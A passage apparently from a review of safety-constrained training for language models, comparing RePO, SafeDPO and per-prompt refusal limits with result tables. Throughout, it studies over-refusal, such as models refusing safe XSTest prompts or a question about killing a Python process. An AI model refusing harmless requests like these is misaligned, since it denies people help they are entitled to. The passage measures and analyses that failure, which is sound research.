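*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of the missing careful answer. Across all its training configurations, safety and helpfulness lay along one downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77), and training for both at once only produced another point on that line. Yet the training data included models that scored highly on both, often through a simple strategy of gathering information and then offering the user clear options without acting directly. Training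 may have missed this strategy because a mixture of bold and overcautious behaviour scored higher, or because the agents rarely tried the careful strategy during training. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to count how often each kind of behaviour occurs as the weight changes, and check whether the careful strategy ever has the highest training score.

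## Whether limits per prompt and limits on refusal change the result

Most cost limits apply to an average over prompts and do not restrict refusals. Some researchers blame this design for both harmful answers and needless refusals. They propose a separate cost limit for each response or each prompt, and one group also caps the probability of refusing a safe request.

### How prompts offset one another

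*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model whose answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one answer is harmful. The paper calls this "safety compensation".

Tightening the limit on average cost may not fix the harmful answer. In this example, a model could meet a limit of −5 by lowering the safe answer's cost from −10 to −15 and leaving the harmful answer unchanged. Refusing to give the soup recipe can help a model meet a tight limit in the same way.

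Suppose every response in the earlier example of borderline and ordinary prompts must have a cost of zero or less. The best model then answers the borderline question carefully and gives the soup recipe, for an average reward of 2.5. A limit on the average cost leads to the same behaviour only if it is set at exactly −2.5. If the limit on each response tightens to −3, the model has to refuse the borderline question but can still give the soup recipe. Limits on each response therefore protect ordinary requests better than borderline ones.

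Limits on each response are also more sensitive to errors in the cost model. Suppose sensitive words wrongly add 1.5 to the cost of every reply to the borderline question. The careful answer then has a cost of +0.5, so a limit of zero on each response forces the model to refuse every time. Under an average limit of zero, the low cost of the soup recipe would offset the error.

### Penalising only harmful responses

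Peng and colleagues' method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces the cost c with max(c, 0) and requires its average to be zero. Because this clipped cost is never negative, its average can be zero only if no response is harmful. In the two-prompt example, the clipped costs are 0 and 5, so nothing offsets the harmful answer's cost. CS-RLHF applies a penalty only when the average cost exceeds the limit, so with a limit of zero it would impose no penalty here.

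In each training batch, RePO trains on reward alone for the safe responses and on (r − λc)/(1 + λ) for the harmful ones, where r is the reward and c is the cost. The weight λ rises with the average clipped cost up to a ceiling, and never falls.

RePO still uses one multiplier, λ, for all prompts. Once λ reaches its ceiling, RePO becomes fixed-weight training with a clipped cost. Its results are therefore better evidence about the choice of cost signal than about whether each prompt needs its own multiplier.

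Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and the two-stage method SACPO. The table shows the change in average reward from the starting model, the average cost, and the share of responses that the cost model and GPT-4o rated safe.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
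| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO scored higher on reward and produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF with both starting models. But the reward and cost scores come from the models used in training. RePO also did better in GPT-4o's evaluation, which is a more independent check.

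The clearest evidence of offsetting comes from training runs on selected prompts. On one set, Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were harmful. Training with Safe RLHF at a limit of zero helped little, while RePO reduced the number of harmful responses. On another set, where the average started near zero, about a third of Safe RLHF's responses were still harmful after training, compared with only a few of RePO's. All results are averaged over five runs. The researchers did not try a stricter average limit, which might also have removed many of the harmful responses.

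The effect of RePO (Peng et al., NeurIPS 2025) on over-refusal is unknown, because the test prompts were mostly malicious, hateful, physically dangerous or controversial and could not show whether the model also refused harmless requests. The average cost was lower than Safe RLHF's, even though RePO puts no direct pressure on costs below zero. This could mean that penalising harmful answers taught the model to refuse more widely, although the rise in reward suggests that it did not refuse everything.

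### A strict limit on every response

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the requirement that a model never give a harmful response. In theory, the best such model has the same response distribution that training for helpfulness alone would produce, but with every harmful response removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

The strict limit need not cause many refusals. For the question about mixing cleaning products, with β = 1 and the same reference model as before, once the direct answer is removed, the best model answers carefully 96% of the time and refuses 4%, for an average cost of about −1.1. A fixed weight of about 1.24 on the ordinary cost gives the same average cost, but that model refuses 27% of the time and gives the harmful direct answer 23% of the time. But the strict limit moves the model further from the reference model, with a KL divergence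 of 1.07 instead of 0.31.

SafeDPO approximates this model by changing the preference data. It reverses pairs in which people preferred a harmful response to a safe one, and discards pairs in which both responses are harmful. Then it trains with DPO, adding a margin Δ that pushes safe and harmful responses further apart. *BSO* (2026) calls this margin a heuristic, though Kim and colleagues prove that it does not change the theoretical optimum.

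On XSTest, SafeDPO gave no harmful replies to the unsafe prompts but fully or partly refused 12.4% of the safe ones. Safe RLHF refused only 3.2% of the safe prompts but gave harmful replies to 15.5% of the unsafe ones. In this comparison, the strict limit changed the trade-off between harmful replies and refusals, and neither method did better on both.

Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict limit, which could make the model cautious when a safe prompt resembles an unsafe one. The theoretical model would keep its safe answers to those prompts, so the more likely cause is that the trained network cannot reliably tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Human annotators saw almost no difference between the methods on 100 questions from Safe RLHF's test data. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF.

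Kim and colleagues also show that helpfulness results depend heavily on the scorer. When they used reward and cost models close to those used to train Safe RLHF, it scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3, but this large lead disappeared with other scorers. Peng and colleagues scored RePO with the same two models, which is another reason to give more weight to their GPT-4o results.

### Limits on refusal itself

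Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, go further by setting limits on refusal in both directions. Their method needs no reward or cost model. It starts from a helpful but unsafe model and two sets of prompts, one safe and one unsafe, then solves

minimise the KL divergence from the helpful model on safe prompts, subject to

- probability of refusal ≥ ε_U for every unsafe prompt,
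- probability of refusal ≤ ε_H for every safe prompt.

The objective keeps ordinary answers close to those of the helpful model. The first limit makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and the second directly targets over-refusal.

In practice, the limits apply to the average log-probability per token of a standard refusal. A minimum of −0.24 means that the tokens have a typical probability of at least 79%. The maximum of −2 for safe prompts means a typical probability of at most about 14%, so a ten-token refusal can have a total probability of only about two in a billion. However, this maximum covers only the standard wording, so the model could still refuse in other words or answer evasively.

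### A multiplier for each prompt

Each training prompt i has its own multiplier λᵢ. Let vᵢ be the amount by which the model misses that prompt's limit, with a negative value when it meets the limit. The method also adds a squared penalty of strength ω, as in the augmented Lagrangian described earlier. The resulting pressure on prompt i is

max(0, λᵢ + ωvᵢ).

Suppose two unsafe prompts both have λᵢ = 0.4, and ω = 2. The model easily meets the limit on the first prompt, with v = −0.5, and misses the limit on the second, with v = +0.5. The pressure is zero on the first prompt and 1.4 on the second. With a step size of 1, the first multiplier falls to 0.2 and the second rises to 0.9. Under an average limit, the two values of v would cancel and the single multiplier would stay at 0.4, even though the model still answers one dangerous request.

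When each prompt has its own limit, each also has its own weight. Hounie and colleagues used about 12,000 unsafe prompts and 1,000 safe ones, so there are about 13,000 weights to find. In theory, training with the right 13,000 fixed weights might produce the same model, but nobody could choose them by hand. Learning the weights as multipliers adds little computation, because training updates only those for the prompts in the current batch.

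### Relaxing limits that are too strict

Some limits may be impossible to meet or wrong. For example, if someone has labelled a harmless question unsafe, a strict limit forces the model to refuse it, and the multiplier keeps growing until it does. Hounie and colleagues therefore let each prompt miss its limit by an amount uᵢ, with a penalty of ρuᵢ², where ρ is a setting they write as β.

The best allowance for a prompt is λᵢ/(2ρ), where λᵢ is the prompt's multiplier, so the limits that are hardest to enforce get the most slack. With a multiplier of 4, a prompt may miss its limit by 0.2 when ρ = 10 and by 0.1 when ρ = 20. The slack also stops multipliers from growing forever on prompts whose limits cannot be met. But the method does not distinguish a mislabelled prompt from a dangerous one that is hard to learn, so it may loosen the limits on both.

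### Results on Llama-7B

The starting model was Llama-7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 long instruction-following examples. The unsafe prompts came from BeaverTails and concerned violence, financial and property crime, or privacy violations.

The table shows all the safety results. The length-adjusted win rate is from AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions in which GPT-5.1 compares each model's responses with the starting model's. The refusal rate is for unsafe BeaverTails prompts not used in training. The last column gives the share of responses that a cost model rated harmless on Safe RLHF's test prompts.

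| Method and setting | KL divergence | Win rate | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.00 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| SafeDPO, Δ = 2 | 1.35 | 24.9% | 36.0% | 40.6% |
| SafeDPO, Δ = 5 | 0.80 | 32.3% | 48.2% | 32.6% |
| SafeDPO, Δ = 10 | 2.69 | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Average limit, −0.32 | 0.34 | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average limit, −0.28 | 0.41 | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
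| Average limit, −0.24 | 0.17 | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Limit per prompt | 0.15 | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Relaxed, ρ = 20 | 0.10 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Relaxed, ρ = 10 | 0.09 | 48.4% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
| Relaxed, ρ = 5 | 0.09 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

Limits per prompt led to almost 100% refusal of unsafe prompts and reduced the win rate by 5 percentage points. The strictest average limit had the same effect on refusals but reduced the win rate by about 9 points. Hounie and colleagues say that the baseline methods also lost 9 points at this refusal rate, but SafeDPO never reached that rate.

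Relaxed limits therefore have an advantage of about 4 points over average limits, based on one win rate per setting. The researchers acknowledge that the average limit of −0.32 was competitive with the relaxed limits at the permissive end. Relaxation also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts, from 99.8% to 73.0% even at the strictest relaxed setting.

Separate results with error ranges suggest that limits per prompt are more reliable. Limits per prompt gave an average KL divergence of 0.2 and 96% harmless responses, with a spread of 2 points. The average limit of −0.24 gave a KL divergence of 5 and 78% harmless responses, with a spread of 30 points, so some runs with that limit must have been much worse than the one in the table. Hounie and colleagues attribute the average limit's lower win rate to a larger departure from the starting model, but the run in the table moved barely further from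 it than the model with limits per prompt did.

SafeDPO performed much worse here than in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where the same cost model rated 97% of its responses harmless. The two sets of experiments used different starting models and training settings, so its low scores here may be partly due to a poor fit with this setup. The average limit is a better baseline because it uses the same refusal terms and the same information about which prompts are safe.

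### Whether tighter averages leave large violations

Hounie and colleagues argue that tightening an average limit does not remove the largest violations. They show this for a re-ranking task, where a model must score a relevant passage above nine others while favouring short passages. As they tightened the average limit, the average violation fell from −59 to −155, where negative values meet the requirement. But the worst 5% of cases did not improve. Their average violation was 112 at the loosest limit and 145 at the strictest, compared with 1.5 or less when limits were set per prompt.

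In the safety results, by contrast, tightening the average limit from −0.32 to −0.24 raised the refusal rate for unsafe prompts from 39.7% to 100%. Results varied widely between runs, so this may not happen every time.

The difference probably arises because a log-probability cannot rise above zero. Under an average limit of −0.24, at most 12% of unsafe prompts can have a log-probability of −2 or less, even if all the others are at zero. Ranking scores have no such ceiling, so easy queries can offset hard ones by any amount. The costs in Safe RLHF are more like ranking scores in this respect, since they can fall far below zero. A bounded or clipped cost might therefore prevent much of the offsetting without a multiplier for each prompt.

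### Whether a fixed weight would do as well

The fixed-weight comparison is much weaker. Hounie and colleagues tried only one safety weight, λ = 5, which gave a KL divergence of 1.9 and 71% harmless responses. They used it for both safe and unsafe prompts, and found that it lowered refusals too much on safe prompts and raised them too little on unsafe ones. They did not test separate weights for the two kinds of prompt, which might correct this.

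A wider search over fixed weights can change the result. In the re-ranking task, which tested five weights from 0.1 to 10, the average violation in the worst 5% of cases fell from 224 at the smallest weight to 21 at the largest. This contradicts the paper's statement that larger fixed weights leave the largest violations in place. Limits per prompt still did better, placing the relevant passage in the top three for 90.3% of queries, compared with 81.3% at a weight of 10.

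On safe prompts, the fixed penalty also keeps rewarding the model for making refusals less likely, even when they are already extremely rare. A fairer baseline would penalise only violations, as RePO does, and weight safe and unsafe prompts separately. If that baseline did as well as the per-prompt limits, the benefit would come from the refusal terms and the clipping rather than from the multipliers.

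In theory, there should be almost no trade-off, because the objective concerns safe prompts and the requirement to refuse concerns unsafe ones. A model that could distinguish them perfectly would answer every safe prompt as before and refuse every unsafe one. A wide range of fixed weights would lead to nearly the same result. The win rate therefore falls because training the network to behave differently on one kind of prompt also changes its behavior on the other. The multipliers may reduce this interference, but the labels that separate safe from unsafe prompts make the better outcome possible.

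Kim and colleagues also compared SafeDPO with Huang and colleagues' two methods, PeCAN and MoCAN, using fixed weights. At a weight of 3.2, PeCAN had a helpfulness score of 0.61 and 90.6% of its responses were harmless, compared with 4.86 and 97.2% for SafeDPO. MoCAN was more helpful than SafeDPO, scoring about 6 to 6.5, but at most 49.8% of its responses were harmless. The highest weight tested for MoCAN was 2, so the comparison does not show how helpful MoCAN would be at SafeDPO's level of safety.

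Hounie and colleagues' experiment on tool use had a broader search, with four fixed weights from 0.1 to 100. The model has to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or say that it cannot help, so it can make a mistake similar to over-refusal. The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3.2 1B. An F1 score combines the share of cases of a type that the model finds with how often it is right when it chooses that type.

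| Method | Asks a follow-up question | Says it cannot help |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| Average limit | 60.2 | 87.1 |
| Limit per prompt | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| CPO | 72.9 | 86.7 |

The average limit did well on requests the model could not fulfil but poorly on those that needed a follow-up question. Limits per prompt reduced this imbalance and beat the best fixed weight on both types of request. However, CPO, a preference-training method with a fixed extra penalty, had a higher average score across all three types of decision. This suggests that limits per prompt can improve results on a type of request where the average limit does poorly, though they do not always give the best overall performance.

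### The untested borderline prompts

Hounie and colleagues designed their cap to prevent over-refusal but did not test it on safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Their safe training prompts and the AlpacaEval prompts were ordinary instructions. A model could satisfy both limits by refusing anything that mentions killing, theft or private data, including a question about how to kill a Python process. The small loss in win rate shows that the model still handles ordinary requests well, which is a much easier test.

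Requiring refusals on the unsafe prompts could also teach the model to over-refuse. People labelled each BeaverTails prompt together with its response, so a prompt may be in the unsafe set because the response was harmful, even if a safe answer was possible. More generally, the method treats refusal as the only correct reply to an unsafe prompt, whereas OpenAI's safe-completion training also allows a partial answer.

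Limits on training prompts may also not carry over to new prompts. In an earlier experiment with Safe RLHF's data, Hounie and colleagues found that limits per prompt changed the likelihood of harmful responses on training prompts but had almost no effect on test prompts. They switched to BeaverTails after seeing this. Adding borderline safe questions to the capped set could teach the model to tell them from harmful ones, but only a test on other kinds of borderline question would show whether it had learned more than the examples.
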